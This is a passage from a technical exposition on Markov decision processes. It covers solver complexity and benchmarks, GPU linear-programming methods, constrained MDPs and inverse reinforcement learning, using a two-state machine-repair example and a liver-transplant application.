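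In 2011 Yinyu Ye proved that the simplex method with Dantzig's rule and policy iteration are both strongly polynomial at a fixed discount factor. With S states and A actions per state, the number of iterations, as Sidford and colleagues give it, is of order

S²A/(1 − γ) × log(S/(1 − γ)).

The bound comes from Bellman slack. If all states have equal starting weight, each has a mass of at least (1 − γ)/S under every policy. Let G be the current policy's suboptimality gap.

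1. By the slack identity, G is a weighted average of the improvements on offer, with the optimal occupancy measure as weights. The largest improvement is therefore at least G. The pivot puts a mass of at least (1 − γ)/S on the new action, so it removes at least that fraction of the gap.
2. G is also a sum of S terms, one for each action in the current policy, each equal to the action's mass times its slack at v⋆. At least one of these actions has a slack of G/S or more, and any policy that uses it has a gap of at least (1 − γ)G/S². Once the gap falls below this level, the action can never return.
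3. Getting there takes about S/(1 − γ) × log(S²/(1 − γ)) pivots, and there are fewer than S × A actions to eliminate.

The argument also covers policy iteration, because its additional switches can only increase the gain. Later work reduced the bound for policy iteration by roughly a factor of S.

These worst-case guarantees are loose. For two actions per state, *A Bound for the Number of Different Basic Solutions* (2011) gives an explicit limit on simplex iterations. The limit is 68 for the machine, which has only four policies. With 100 states, it is about 40 million at γ = 0.5 and 2.8 billion at γ = 0.99, both far below the number of policies, which is about 10³⁰.

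The factor 1/(1 − γ) matters when γ is close to 1. Post and Ye proved in *The simplex method is strongly polynomial for deterministic Markov decision processes* (2012) that Dantzig's rule has a polynomial bound that does not depend on γ for deterministic MDPs, in which each action has only one possible next state.

Policy iteration has no such guarantee. In 2010 Fearnley built average-reward MDPs on which it takes exponentially many iterations, and in 2012 Hollanders and colleagues did the same for discounted MDPs, but both constructions needed random transitions. *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (Zhong and Ye, 2026) shows that policy iteration can also take exponentially many iterations on deterministic MDPs with at most two actions per state. In its construction each policy encodes a binary number, and policy iteration counts up through the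 numbers. The result is compatible with Ye's bound because the discount factor is so close to 1 that 1/(1 − γ) is exponential in the number of states. Zhong and Ye attribute the difference between the two methods to "algorithmic anarchy", meaning that policy iteration chooses each state's action as if the actions in the other states will stay the same, as it did for Worn in the machine example.

A strongly polynomial algorithm for general linear programs would also solve MDPs with random transitions and arbitrary γ in strongly polynomial time, since every MDP can be written as a linear program. In June, *Randomization for Faster Exact Optimization of Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2026) described finding such an algorithm as an outstanding open problem. Natura (2026), in *Circuit Diameter of Polyhedra is Strongly Polynomial*, proved that a short path to the optimum always exists if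 steps may leave the edges of the polyhedron and follow certain other directions, though an algorithm would still have to find that path. In October, *Solving Classes of Linear Programs with Strongly Polynomial Straight Line Complexity* (2026) addressed some classes of linear programs.

Running time also depends on how long each iteration takes. Sidford and colleagues list running times for finding approximate solutions. Ignoring logarithmic factors, these are S²A/(1 − γ) for value iteration and S^2.5 A for interior-point methods, which solve linear programs by moving through the inside of the polytope. The interior-point bound is smaller only if 1/(1 − γ) exceeds the square root of S. With 10,000 states, that means a discount factor above 0.99.

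### Measured running times

*The revised practitioner's guide to MDP model checking algorithms* (Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough comparison of the three kinds of algorithm in practice. It comes from probabilistic model checking, where engineers use MDPs to verify protocols and control systems. The study ran the algorithms in two independent programs, Storm and mcsta, with ten linear-programming solvers, using both floating-point arithmetic, which rounds, and exact fractions. The tasks were to find the best or worst probability of ever reaching a target and the expected total reward before reaching it.

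They had three benchmark sets. The largest pools standard verification models, grid worlds and models with loops in which the process can stay forever. From it they selected 80 varied problems that were neither trivial nor hopeless. The third set consists of 200 numerically difficult problems from a system that monitors risk while a machine is operating. On the 80 problems, with 15 minutes, four processor cores and default solver settings, the results included these:

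| Method | Correct | Wrong | No result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value iteration (Storm) | 74 | 5 | 1 |
| Value iteration (mcsta) | 72 | 7 | 1 |
| Linear program, Gurobi (Storm) | 47 | 1 | 32 |
| Linear program, COPT (mcsta) | 44 | 1 | 35 |
| Linear program, HiGHS (mcsta) | 38 | 1 | 41 |
| Linear program, SoPlex with exact fractions (Storm) | 10 | 0 | 70 |
| Linear program, Z3 with exact fractions (Storm) | 1 | 0 | 79 |

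Value iteration gave wrong answers because these problems have no discounting. Without it, the Bellman update is no longer a contraction, and small changes between updates do not prove that the values are nearly right. Optimistic value iteration fixes this by running ordinary value iteration from below, guessing an upper bound slightly above the result, and accepting the guess if another update does not raise it in any state. This test is the feasibility condition v ≥ Tv of the value program. In Storm, the optimistic version solved 77 of the 80 problems with no wrong answers, and Hartmanns and colleagues recommend it as a "sensible default".

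Solving the strongly connected parts of the state graph one at a time improved linear programming's performance, as did using a short run of value iteration to bound the variables. Linear programming was still slower than the alternatives on almost all of the general problems. It did well on the monitoring problems, where the process keeps returning to its initial state and information about distant rewards spreads very slowly. On these problems, linear programming and policy iteration clearly beat value iteration, which often gave wrong answers.

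Solvers that are exact in theory can also fail. Hartmanns and colleagues built an MDP with two chains of n states, in which the good action moves one step forward with probability 1/2 and otherwise returns to the start. The best probability of reaching the target is 2/3, but for large enough n, every floating-point solver returned a value close to 1/2. Gurobi failed beyond n = 18 with its default settings, and tightening the tolerance a thousandfold raised that limit only to 28. Policy iteration failed beyond n = 20. An analyst who needs a guaranteed answer has to use exact arithmetic, which takes more computation. Exact policy iteration solved 50 of the 80 problems, and significantly more when it started from a policy found by a short run of value iteration.

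These results apply only partly to discounted problems. Discounting restores the contraction and the simple stopping rule, so value iteration should do at least as well as in these results when γ is moderate. As γ approaches 1, the difficulties of the undiscounted case gradually return.

An analyst who wants the occupancy measure d can still compute it without solving the linear program. Value iteration produces a policy, the flow constraints for that policy form a system of S linear equations, and solving that system gives d.

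### Solvers for graphics processors

Newer solvers that run on graphics processing units (GPUs) might change the comparison. A GPU has thousands of small cores that perform the same simple operation in parallel. Lu and Yang (2025) explain in *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions* that this doesn't suit the older methods, because simplex pivots have to follow one another and interior-point methods repeatedly factorise large matrices. First-order methods do little more than multiply a matrix by a vector, and in Lu and Yang's tests the GPU's advantage on that operation grew with the size of the problem.

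The main first-order method is the primal-dual hybrid gradient. Applied to the occupancy program, it keeps a guess for d and a guess for v and alternates two updates, with small step sizes τ and σ:

d_new(s,a) = max { 0, d(s,a) − τ z(s,a) }

v_new(s) = v(s) + σ [ mass leaving s − starting mass − discounted mass arriving ].

The first update moves mass away from actions with positive slack. The second raises the value of a state if more mass leaves than arrives, which makes the state more attractive to enter and its own actions less attractive. The second update uses 2d_new − d for the masses, a small extrapolation that keeps the two guesses from cycling.

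*cuPDLPx* (Lu, Peng and Yang, 2025) improved an earlier GPU solver of this kind, mainly by pulling each step towards an anchor point, resetting the anchor when the error has fallen enough, and rebalancing the two step sizes. The new solver was 2.5 to 5 times as fast as its predecessor on 383 linear programs from a standard library and 3 to 6.8 times as fast on another 49. *D-PDLP* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) divided the constraint matrix among several GPUs. On very large problems, using eight GPUs instead of one cut the typical solution time from 187 to 78 seconds, and the largest speedup was about sixfold. On small problems, eight GPUs were slower than one.

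Neither study names an MDP among its test problems. The closest problem in D-PDLP's tests is PageRank, which scores a web page by the share of time spent there by a random surfer who sometimes jumps to a new starting page. Its equations are flow constraints with one action per state. A random network of 10 million pages took 10 seconds on one GPU and 4 on eight. This is encouraging for the flow constraints, but because PageRank involves no decisions, it gives no evidence about problems with nearly tied actions or about the quality of a policy read from an approximate solution. Sidford and colleagues warn that values within ε of the optimum do not necessarily yield a policy within ε of the best. Hartmanns and colleagues used only simplex and interior-point solvers, so a direct test of GPU methods against value iteration on MDPs would be valuable. If there are too many states to list, all of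 these methods need approximation first.

### Limits on other totals

Speed matters less when the modeller has a second concern besides reward. Suppose each action uses k(s,a) units of fuel, staff time or risk, and the discounted average must not exceed b. The occupancy program needs only one more row:

Σ d(s,a) k(s,a) ≤ b.

The result is a constrained MDP. The ordinary Bellman equation can't express the limit, because the best action in one state depends on how much of that limit the policy uses in other states.

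In the machine example, suppose the repair crew can spend at most a tenth of discounted time on Worn machines, so d(Worn,repair) ≤ 0.1. The unconstrained optimum exceeds this limit, with d(Worn,repair) = 0.2. By the earlier elimination of variables, each unit of d(Worn,run) reduces d(Worn,repair) by 0.6 and total reward by 0.04, while each unit of d(Good,repair) reduces them by 0.2 and 0.68. Leaving some Worn machines running therefore loses less reward for the same reduction in repairs. Setting d(Worn,run) = 1/6 meets the cap exactly. This gives the occupancy measure of the operator who chose between two policies by tossing a coin, so the memoryless policy repairs a Worn machine with probability 0.375. The total reward is 0.733 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.673.

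The optimal policy must now randomise. Always repairing a Worn machine breaks the cap unless the operator also repairs Good machines, which earns nothing. The best deterministic policy that respects the cap is always to run the machine, which earns a total of 0.667. The cap cuts the edge between "run, then repair" and "always run", creating a new vertex partway along it. Each side constraint adds one row, which by the counting argument for vertices allows one more positive entry. With K side constraints, some optimal policy therefore randomises in at most K states.

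The dual has a new variable λ ≥ 0 for the cap, and its constraints charge λ for every unit of the limited resource:

v(s) ≥ r(s,a) − λ k(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) v(s′).

Its objective is (1 − γ) Σ μ(s) v(s) + λb. At the optimum, λ is the shadow price of the cap, which is the extra total reward per unit of a small increase in b. Each extra unit of repair share lets d(Worn,run) fall by 1/0.6, which raises total reward by 0.04/0.6 = 1/15. The shadow price is therefore 1/15 for any cap between 0 and 0.2, and zero above 0.2, where the operator doesn't use the whole allowance.

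The multiplier also explains why the operator randomises. Adding the multiplier, 1/15, to the repair cost of 0.6 gives 2/3, the cost at which repairing a Worn machine and running it are equally good, so the cap determines the mixture. An observer who sees only the mixture could not tell a capped operator from an uncapped one whose repairs cost 2/3, which complicates inferring an agent's constraints.

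A side constraint may also make the program infeasible. If a contract requires the machine to run in Good condition for 90% of discounted time, the program has no solution, because no policy exceeds 80%. The limit also applies only on average over possible histories, so a particular machine may wear out early and often and need far more repairs than average. An average limit may suit a fleet of machines with one repair crew, but it is too weak as a strict safety limit.

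### Dependence on the starting distribution

An unconstrained MDP has a policy that is best from every state, but a constrained one generally does not, because the cap applies to an average over starting states and the best policy under it depends on where the process begins. If the machine starts Worn, the policy that repairs with probability 0.375 spends 0.3 of discounted time on repairs, three times the cap. The best policy for that start repairs with probability about 0.107 and earns a total of 0.0067.

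Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, ask how much the best total can change when the start changes, without solving the program again. They derive three bounds:

- The duality bound keeps the old v and λ and puts the new starting distribution into the dual objective. This is valid because the starting distribution does not appear in the dual constraints, so the old solution remains feasible. It needs one solved program and was the tightest in their experiments, but it gives only an upper bound.
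- The perturbation bound uses the distance between the two starting distributions and the sensitivity of the optimal solution. It also needs one solved program and provides a lower bound too, but it was looser by up to two orders of magnitude.
- The concavity bound combines the optimal totals for each single starting state and for a uniform start. It requires S + 1 solved programs and was the loosest.

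For the machine, the solution for a Good start has v(Good) = 4/3, v(Worn) = 0 and λ = 1/15. For a Worn start, the duality bound is 0.5 × 0 + 0.1/15 = 0.0067, which happens to equal the true optimum. The bound applies only to the best achievable total, so the old policy may no longer satisfy the cap. Tercan and Ozay note that if the start is uncertain, a policy that remembers the initial state can be optimal for each one, but this requires solving a separate program for every possible start.

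### Concave objectives

The objective need not be linear either. A modeller might want the agent to spread its time over many states, or to stay close to a reference pattern of behaviour. If the objective is a concave function of d, meaning that a mixture of two occupancy measures scores at least the same weighted average of their scores, any local optimum over the polytope is also global. Milosevic and Scherf point out that dynamic programming no longer applies to such problems, because the value of an action depends on everything else the agent does. One can still use the slope of the objective at the current d as an ordinary reward function, improve the policy a little and recalculate. The optimum can lie anywhere in the polytope. For example, if the machine's owner replaces the firm cap with a penalty of (d(Worn,repair) − 0.1)², subtracted from the total reward, the best repair share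 is 0.133, which lies partway along an edge, and the operator repairs a Worn machine with probability 0.545.

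## Finding every reward that explains the behaviour

The forward task starts from known rewards. Suppose instead that the rewards are unknown and an observer wants to explain the behaviour of an agent, called the demonstrator. The observer knows the demonstrator's full policy π, the transition probabilities, the discount factor and the starting distribution. The feasible reward set contains every reward function under which π is optimal. It always includes the reward that is zero everywhere, which makes all policies equally good, and infinitely many others.

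One can describe the set of rewards that explain the behaviour by inequalities on the policy, by linear-programming duality or by the geometry of the occupancy polytope. All three descriptions give the same set if the demonstrator reaches every state.

### Inequalities on the policy

Take a deterministic policy π and a candidate reward r. The policy is optimal exactly when no one-step deviation pays:

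v(s; π) ≥ r(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) v(s′; π) for every s and a.

If some deviation from π increases the value, π is not optimal. If none does, the values v(s; π) satisfy every constraint of the value program, so they are at least v⋆ in every state. No policy can do better than v⋆, so π is optimal.

The values are themselves linear in the rewards. Let P_π be the matrix of transition probabilities under π, and P_a the matrix for an agent that takes action a in every state. Let r_π and r_a be the matching vectors of rewards. Then v = (I − γP_π)⁻¹ r_π, where I is the identity matrix, and substituting this into the inequalities removes v:

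r_π − r_a + γ (P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ r_π ≥ 0 for every action a.

This characterisation comes from Ng and Russell, whose initial results assumed that rewards depend only on the state. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments* (Choi and Kim, 2011) proves the version above, in which rewards also depend on the action.

For the machine, suppose the operator runs it when Good and repairs it when Worn, and leave all four rewards free. The policy's values are

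v(Good) = 1.6 r(Good,run) + 0.4 r(Worn,repair)

v(Worn) = 0.8 r(Good,run) + 1.2 r(Worn,repair).

Repairing a Good machine must not pay, so v(Good) ≥ r(Good,repair) + 0.5 v(Good). Leaving a Worn machine running must not pay either, so v(Worn) ≥ r(Worn,run) + 0.5 v(Worn). Substituting the values and clearing fractions gives

4 r(Good,run) + r(Worn,repair) ≥ 5 r(Good,repair)

2 r(Good,run) + 3 r(Worn,repair) ≥ 5 r(Worn,run).

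These two inequalities describe the whole feasible reward set. The original rewards satisfy them with margins of 3.4 and 0.2, five times the Bellman slacks of 0.68 and 0.04. If both inequalities are strict, run-then-repair is the only optimal policy. If either holds with equality, another policy is also optimal.

The machine example also shows why it matters that the reward can depend on actions. If the reward depended only on the state, the inequalities would reduce to r(Worn) ≥ r(Good) and r(Good) ≥ r(Worn), so only constant rewards would explain the behaviour. The operator risks leaving Good and leaves Worn as soon as it can, so a state-only reward cannot favour either state. An analyst who fitted such a reward would wrongly conclude that the operator was indifferent, because the model leaves out the cost of repairs.

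Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a geometric test for state-only rewards. They treat the coefficients of each inequality as a point and look for a plane through the origin with all the points on one side. If the origin lies outside the convex hull of the points (the smallest convex set containing them), some reward makes the policy strictly optimal. If the origin lies on the hull's boundary, some non-zero rewards make the policy optimal, but none makes it strictly optimal. The machine is in this borderline case because its points, (−0.4, 0.4) and (0.8, −0.8), lie on opposite sides of the origin. Komanduru and Honorio also list a case in which the origin is inside the hull and only the zero reward works. That case cannot occur with valid transition probabilities, because they sum to 1 for every action. The coefficients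 of each inequality therefore sum to zero, and any constant reward satisfies every inequality.

### Keeping the values as unknowns

The matrix inverse is convenient for two states but awkward for thousands. The alternative is to leave v in the problem as a second set of unknowns. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, describe the set this way for a demonstrator with occupancy measure d. A reward r is feasible exactly when some v satisfies

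(1 − γ) Σₛ μ(s) v(s) − Σ d(s,a) r(s,a) = 0

v(s) ≥ r(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) v(s′) for every s and a.

The first line requires a zero duality gap, so the value program and the occupancy program have equal objective values. The second requires the Bellman slack z(s,a) to be non-negative. By complementary slackness, the slack is then zero for every state-action pair the demonstrator uses. This makes v equal to the demonstrator's own value in every state it reaches, and the second line then means that no deviation gives a higher return. Unlike the matrix formula, this version needs no change for a randomised policy.

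Rearranging the definition of the slack gives a recipe for writing down feasible rewards directly:

r(s,a) = v(s) − γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) v(s′) − z(s,a),

where v can be anything, z is non-negative, and z is zero for the pairs that the demonstrator uses. For run-then-repair, choose v(Good) = 2 and v(Worn) = 1, with a slack of 0.5 for repairing when Good and 0.25 for running when Worn. The resulting rewards are 1.25 and 0.5 for running and repairing a Good machine, and 0.25 and 0 for running and repairing a Worn one. They explain the operator's behaviour as well as the true rewards do.

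*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) uses this explicit form for demonstrators who visit every state, with the advantage, which is minus the slack, in place of z. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits Ng and colleagues with the implicit description of the set and Metelli and colleagues (2021) with the explicit one, and adapts both to finite horizons. Each step h then has its own values:

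r_h(s,a) = v_h(s) − Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) v_{h+1}(s′) − z_h(s,a).

The printed lemma has a plus sign before the sum, which is a slip that anyone coding the formula should correct.

### Testing rewards with a linear program

The conditions are linear in r and v jointly, because everything that multiplies them is known. An observer can test a candidate reward by fixing r and using a solver to check whether any v satisfies the conditions. This is a linear program with S unknowns, one equation and S × A inequalities. For a single, fully specified candidate, it is often simpler to compute the policy's values and check whether any deviation would improve on them. The linear program is more useful when the observer knows only some of the rewards. The unknown rewards remain variables, any further linear knowledge about them becomes a constraint, and the solver can find the largest and smallest feasible value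 of each.

Suppose the observer knows every reward in the machine problem except the repair cost c. The largest cost that could explain run-then-repair is the solution of

maximise c

subject to v(Good) = 1 + 0.25 v(Good) + 0.25 v(Worn)

v(Worn) = −c + 0.5 v(Good)

v(Good) ≥ 0.5 v(Good)

v(Worn) ≥ 0.5 v(Worn).

The two equations give v(Worn) = 0.8 − 1.2c, and the last inequality requires this to be at least zero, so c ≤ 2/3. The other inequality only requires c ≤ 4. Minimising c instead has no finite answer, because an operator paid to repair Worn machines would behave the same way. The true cost is 0.6, but the behaviour is equally consistent with 0.1 or −5.

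The bound depends on what the observer knows. If the reward for running a Good machine is an unknown R, the observer can conclude only that c ≤ 2R/3 and c ≤ 4R, and the second bound matters only if R is negative. If the observer knows that repairing a Good machine costs the same c as repairing a Worn one, c must also be at least −1, because an operator who earned more than 1 per repair would repair Good machines too.

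The same linear conditions can serve as constraints with other objective functions. For example, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process* (Qiao and Beling, 2012) finds the most probable reward under a Gaussian prior, subject to Ng and Russell's inequalities, by solving a convex quadratic program.

### States the demonstrator never reaches

Rewards can satisfy the duality conditions but violate the policy inequalities when the policy leaves some states unreached. Suppose the cautious operator, who would repair in either state, starts with a Good machine and so never reaches Worn. Let running a Good machine and repairing a Worn one each earn −1, and let the other two actions earn 0. Repairing a Good machine forever earns 0, the most that any policy can earn from Good, so these rewards satisfy the duality conditions. They violate the policy inequalities because repairing a Worn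 machine would earn the operator 1 less than continuing to run it.

The policy inequalities are appropriate if the observer has learned, perhaps by asking, what the demonstrator would do in every state. If the observer has only seen the demonstrator act, it can only guess what the demonstrator would do in unreached states, and imposing that guess would exclude rewards consistent with the observed behaviour.

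### The normal cone

The geometric description goes back to the definition of optimality. The demonstrator's occupancy measure d is optimal if it earns at least as much as every other point d′ of the occupancy polytope:

Σ r(s,a) [d(s,a) − d′(s,a)] ≥ 0 for every d′ in the polytope.

The rewards r for which d is optimal form the normal cone to the polytope at d. As vectors, they point in the directions in which no point of the polytope lies further out than d.

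A linear objective always has an optimal vertex, so comparing d with the vertices is enough. The machine's polytope is a triangle, and run-then-repair is one of its corners, with total reward 0.8 r(Good,run) + 0.2 r(Worn,repair). The comparison with "always run" is

0.8 r(Good,run) + 0.2 r(Worn,repair) ≥ (2/3) r(Good,run) + (1/3) r(Worn,run),

which, multiplied by 15, is the inequality 2 r(Good,run) + 3 r(Worn,repair) ≥ 5 r(Worn,run). The comparison with repairing a Good machine forever gives the other one. With many states this list of vertices would be far too long to write out, which is why the other two descriptions are better for computation.

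Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) show in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, in an ordinary MDP, every member of the normal cone is the sum of two parts. The first has the form v(s) − γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) v(s′). The second lowers the reward of some unused state-action pairs and leaves all other rewards unchanged. This sum matches the explicit formula, where the slack is the amount by which each unused pair's reward is lowered, so the geometric and duality descriptions define the same set.

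### Two routes to the same conditions

Operations researchers began with the geometric definition, under which an observed solution is optimal if it is at least as good as every alternative. They wrote one inequality per alternative, which limited them mainly to problems with finitely many candidate solutions, such as Burton and Toint's shortest-path problems. In 2001, Ahuja and Orlin used dual conditions that removed the need to list the alternatives. Later researchers instead required the primal and dual objectives to be equal, which defines the same set.

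Ng and Russell had derived the MDP version from the Bellman equation a year earlier. They also avoided listing every alternative policy, in their case because if no one-step deviation improves a policy, no other deviation does either. The state values in their argument are the dual variables of the occupancy program, so applying Ahuja and Orlin's method to that program would have given Ng and Russell's inequalities.

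Operations researchers still call a parameter "inverse-feasible" if it makes the observed decision optimal, while most work on IRL refers to the feasible reward set. Some papers draw on both traditions. Choi and Kim listed inverse optimisation among their keywords in 2011. *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces* (2024) uses the operations-research term, derives the set from linear-programming duality and proves that it is a convex cone, which means that the sum of two feasible cost functions is feasible, and so is any positive multiple of one.

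### What one environment cannot reveal

Some differences between reward functions do not affect which policies are optimal in a given environment, so an observer cannot detect them from any amount of optimal behaviour there. The simplest are positive scaling and constant shifts, which leave the ranking of policies unchanged. Kim and colleagues fix the scale by considering only non-negative rewards that sum to 1, but this still allows a constant reward function, under which all policies are equally good.

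Potential shaping is less obvious. Choose any number φ(s) for each state, called its potential, and change the rewards to

r′(s,a) = r(s,a) + φ(s) − γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) φ(s′).

The agent gains φ(s) when it acts in s, and loses the discounted potential of the state where it lands. Along any history the extra terms are

φ(s₀) − γφ(s₁) + γφ(s₁) − γ²φ(s₂) + γ²φ(s₂) − …,

and everything cancels except φ(s₀). The value of every policy from state s therefore rises by the same amount, φ(s), and the ranking of policies does not change. Every Bellman slack at v⋆ stays the same too. Adding a constant k to every reward is the special case in which every state has the potential k/(1 − γ).

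Give the machine a potential of 0 when Good and 0.6 when Worn:

| Rewards | Good, run | Good, repair | Worn, run | Worn, repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.6 |
| Shaped | 0.85 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |

Under the shaped rewards, repairs are free and a Worn machine still earns something, but run-then-repair still has a total reward of 0.68 and always running still has 0.667. An observer who knows none of the rewards therefore cannot tell whether repairs cost anything. The observer could bound the repair cost by 2/3 only because they knew the other three rewards.

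The two sets of rewards stop being equivalent when the environment changes, because the shaping term depends on the transition probabilities and the discount factor. If a Good machine wears out with probability 0.75 instead of 0.5, it is best to leave a Worn machine alone under the original rewards, but someone who had recovered the shaped rewards would wrongly predict that the agent repairs it. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, when an agent's objective includes a suitable smoothing term, a recovered reward carries over to all nearby transition laws and arbitrary limits on other totals only if it matches the true reward up to a constant.

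*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) proved that shaping preserves optimal policies. It also proved a converse, that any transformation other than shaping and positive scaling may lead to suboptimal policies unless one assumes more about the MDP. The converse concerns transformations that must be safe in every MDP. The explicit formula also allows the observer to lower the reward of any unused action because the observer here knows the transitions and the optimal policy. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the earlier result to the full set of transformations that preserve optimal policies.

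Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out that the ambiguity remains even with perfect information about optimal behaviour. Removing it requires demonstrations under other conditions or further assumptions about the reward.

### Deterministic and randomised behaviour

The size of the feasible set depends on where the demonstrator's occupancy measure lies in the polytope. In the explicit formula, the values v add one free number per state, which corresponds to reward shaping. Each unused action adds a slack, which can be any non-negative number. Run-then-repair has two unused actions, so its feasible rewards fill a solid wedge of the four-dimensional space of rewards. If both slacks are positive, the policy remains optimal after a small change to any of the rewards.

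Now suppose that the operator repairs a Worn machine with probability 0.375. It uses both actions in Worn, so both must have zero slack, and one inequality becomes an equation:

2 r(Good,run) + 3 r(Worn,repair) = 5 r(Worn,run).

The set of feasible rewards now has one fewer dimension. If c is the only unknown, the observer can conclude that c is exactly 2/3, because an optimal operator with no other constraints mixes two actions only when they are equally good.

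Within the plane of the triangle, the normal cone at a corner contains every direction between the perpendiculars to the two edges that meet there. Along an edge, it contains only the perpendicular to that edge, and in the interior it contains no direction. The shaping directions are perpendicular to the plane, so they belong to the cone at every point.

A narrower set of feasible rewards is not always more informative. If the operator randomises in both states, every slack must be zero and the only feasible rewards are shaped versions of the zero reward. All policies are equally good under these rewards, so the observer learns only that the operator, if optimal, is indifferent between them.

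If the operator randomises because d(Worn,repair) is capped at 0.1, we can no longer conclude that c is exactly 2/3. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that a binding limit adds another direction to the normal cone. For this cap, the added direction raises the reward for repairing a Worn machine, so we can again conclude only that c ≤ 2/3.

Randomising can be more informative if the agent's objective favours it. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example with one state and two actions, with rewards 0 and 2. An agent that receives an entropy bonus, a reward for spreading its choices, takes the better action with probability 0.88. The logarithm of the odds, 0.88 to 0.12, is about 2, so an observer who knows the size of the bonus can recover the difference between the rewards exactly. In an MDP, the observer can recover the reward up to potential shaping in the same way. If the agent instead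 pays a penalty of half the sum of the squared action frequencies, it always takes the better action, and the observer can conclude only that the difference is at least 1. With neither a bonus nor a penalty, the observer could conclude from the same behaviour only that the chosen action's reward is no smaller than the other's.

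## Narrowing the set and choosing one reward

A solver given only the feasibility conditions may return the zero reward or another constant reward, and a solver that starts from zero stops immediately. These rewards are called degenerate because they make every policy optimal, so they don't help predict what the agent will do.

Some degenerate rewards look informative. Suppose a solver returns 0.75 for running a Good machine, 0.5 for repairing it, 0 for running a Worn machine and −0.5 for repairing it. Every policy earns a total of exactly 0.5 under this reward, even though it appears to describe an operator who values production and dislikes paying for repairs. It is the zero reward after potential shaping, with a potential of 1 for Good and 0 for Worn. The analyst can detect this by computing the Bellman slacks, which are all zero.

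In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch mention another trivial answer, which gives the observed action in each state any positive reward and every other action zero. This works if the positive reward is the same in every state, but it can fail otherwise. For example, if the operator who repairs in both states received a reward of 0.01 for repairing a Good machine and 1 for repairing a Worn one, it would be better to run the Good machine until it wears out.

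To get a useful answer, the analyst has to add an objective that selects one reward from the set. For the operator who runs a Good machine and repairs a Worn one, four common objectives give very different answers:

| Selection rule | Good, run | Good, repair | Worn, run | Worn, repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (True rewards) | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.6 |
| Smallest total change from a prior with c = 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.2 | −1 |
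| Largest margin, rewards between −1 and 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Largest margin with a strong sparsity penalty | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Centre of the set | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

### The smallest change from a prior estimate

If the analyst already has an estimate r̂ of the rewards, a natural choice is the feasible reward closest to it. According to Chan, Mahmood and Zhu's review *Inverse Optimization: Theory and Applications*, minimising this distance is the most common objective in inverse optimisation. For an MDP, the program minimises ‖r − r̂‖ over all r and v that satisfy the feasibility conditions.

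Suppose the analyst's prior has the correct rewards except for a repair cost of 1. Repairing a Worn machine is then a mistake, because 2 r(Good,run) + 3 r(Worn,repair) falls short of 5 r(Worn,run) by 1. The correction depends on how the analyst measures distance:

- The smallest total change lowers the reward for running a Worn machine by 0.2 and leaves everything else alone, because that reward has the largest coefficient in the violated inequality.
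- The smallest maximum change moves three rewards by 0.1 each, to 1.1 for running a Good machine, −0.1 for running a Worn one and −0.9 for repairing it.
- If the analyst is certain of every reward except c, the answer is c = 2/3.

Ahuja and Orlin give a formula for the first kind of answer. Once the solver has found the best v, a reward changes only if its slack violates the optimality conditions, and it changes by the size of the violation. In the example, the prior gives v(Worn) = −0.4, so running a Worn machine has a slack of −0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4 = −0.2, and its reward falls by 0.2.

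When the analyst sets the parameters, as with the road tolls in Ahuja and Orlin's example, the choice of distance is a choice between minimising the total toll and minimising the highest toll on any road. When the analyst is estimating someone's rewards, the distance is an assumption about the errors in the prior. Minimising the total change suits a prior with a few large errors, and minimising the maximum change suits one with many small errors. Ahuja and Orlin also allow a weight on each entry, so the analyst can give higher weights to rewards they know well.

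This rule has two weaknesses. If the prior already explains the behaviour, the program returns it unchanged, so a prior of c = 0.3 stays at 0.3 although the true cost is 0.6. Otherwise, the nearest feasible reward lies on the boundary of the set, where the observed policy ties with another. All three corrections above make the operator indifferent between repairing a Worn machine and leaving it, although the observed behaviour is no evidence of indifference.

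The rule is still used for harder problems. For problems where some decisions must be whole numbers, *Inverse Mixed Integer Optimization* (2025) combines interior-point and cutting-plane methods to look for costs very close to the nominal ones.

### A patient who chose an early liver transplant

Erkin, Bailey and colleagues (2010), in *Eliciting Patients' Revealed Preferences*, applied this program to a medical decision. Doctors and health economists often need to know how much patients value life in different states of health, and they usually ask patients abstract questions to find out. Erkin and colleagues thought this method had significant drawbacks, so they inferred the values from a decision a patient had actually made.

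*Living-Donor Liver Transplantation Timing Under Ambiguous Health State Transition Probabilities* (Kaufman, Schaefer and Roberts, 2017) describes a standard model for deciding when a patient with end-stage liver disease should receive part of a living donor's liver. The state is the patient's MELD score, which runs from 6 to 40 and is higher for sicker patients. Each day the patient either waits or has the transplant. Waiting earns one day of life, after which the score may change or the patient may die. A transplant ends the process and earns the patient's expected discounted remaining life, which depends on the current score. Transplanting immediately is usually not optimal, because the patient can still get some use out of the old liver.

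Erkin and colleagues assumed that patients maximise their expected quality-adjusted life, in which a day in poor health can count for less than a full day. Their prior was the expected number of life days, with every day counted fully. The patient had the transplant earlier than would have been optimal under this prior. They then used the inverse program to find the values closest to the prior that would make the actual timing optimal, with constraints on how the values could change.

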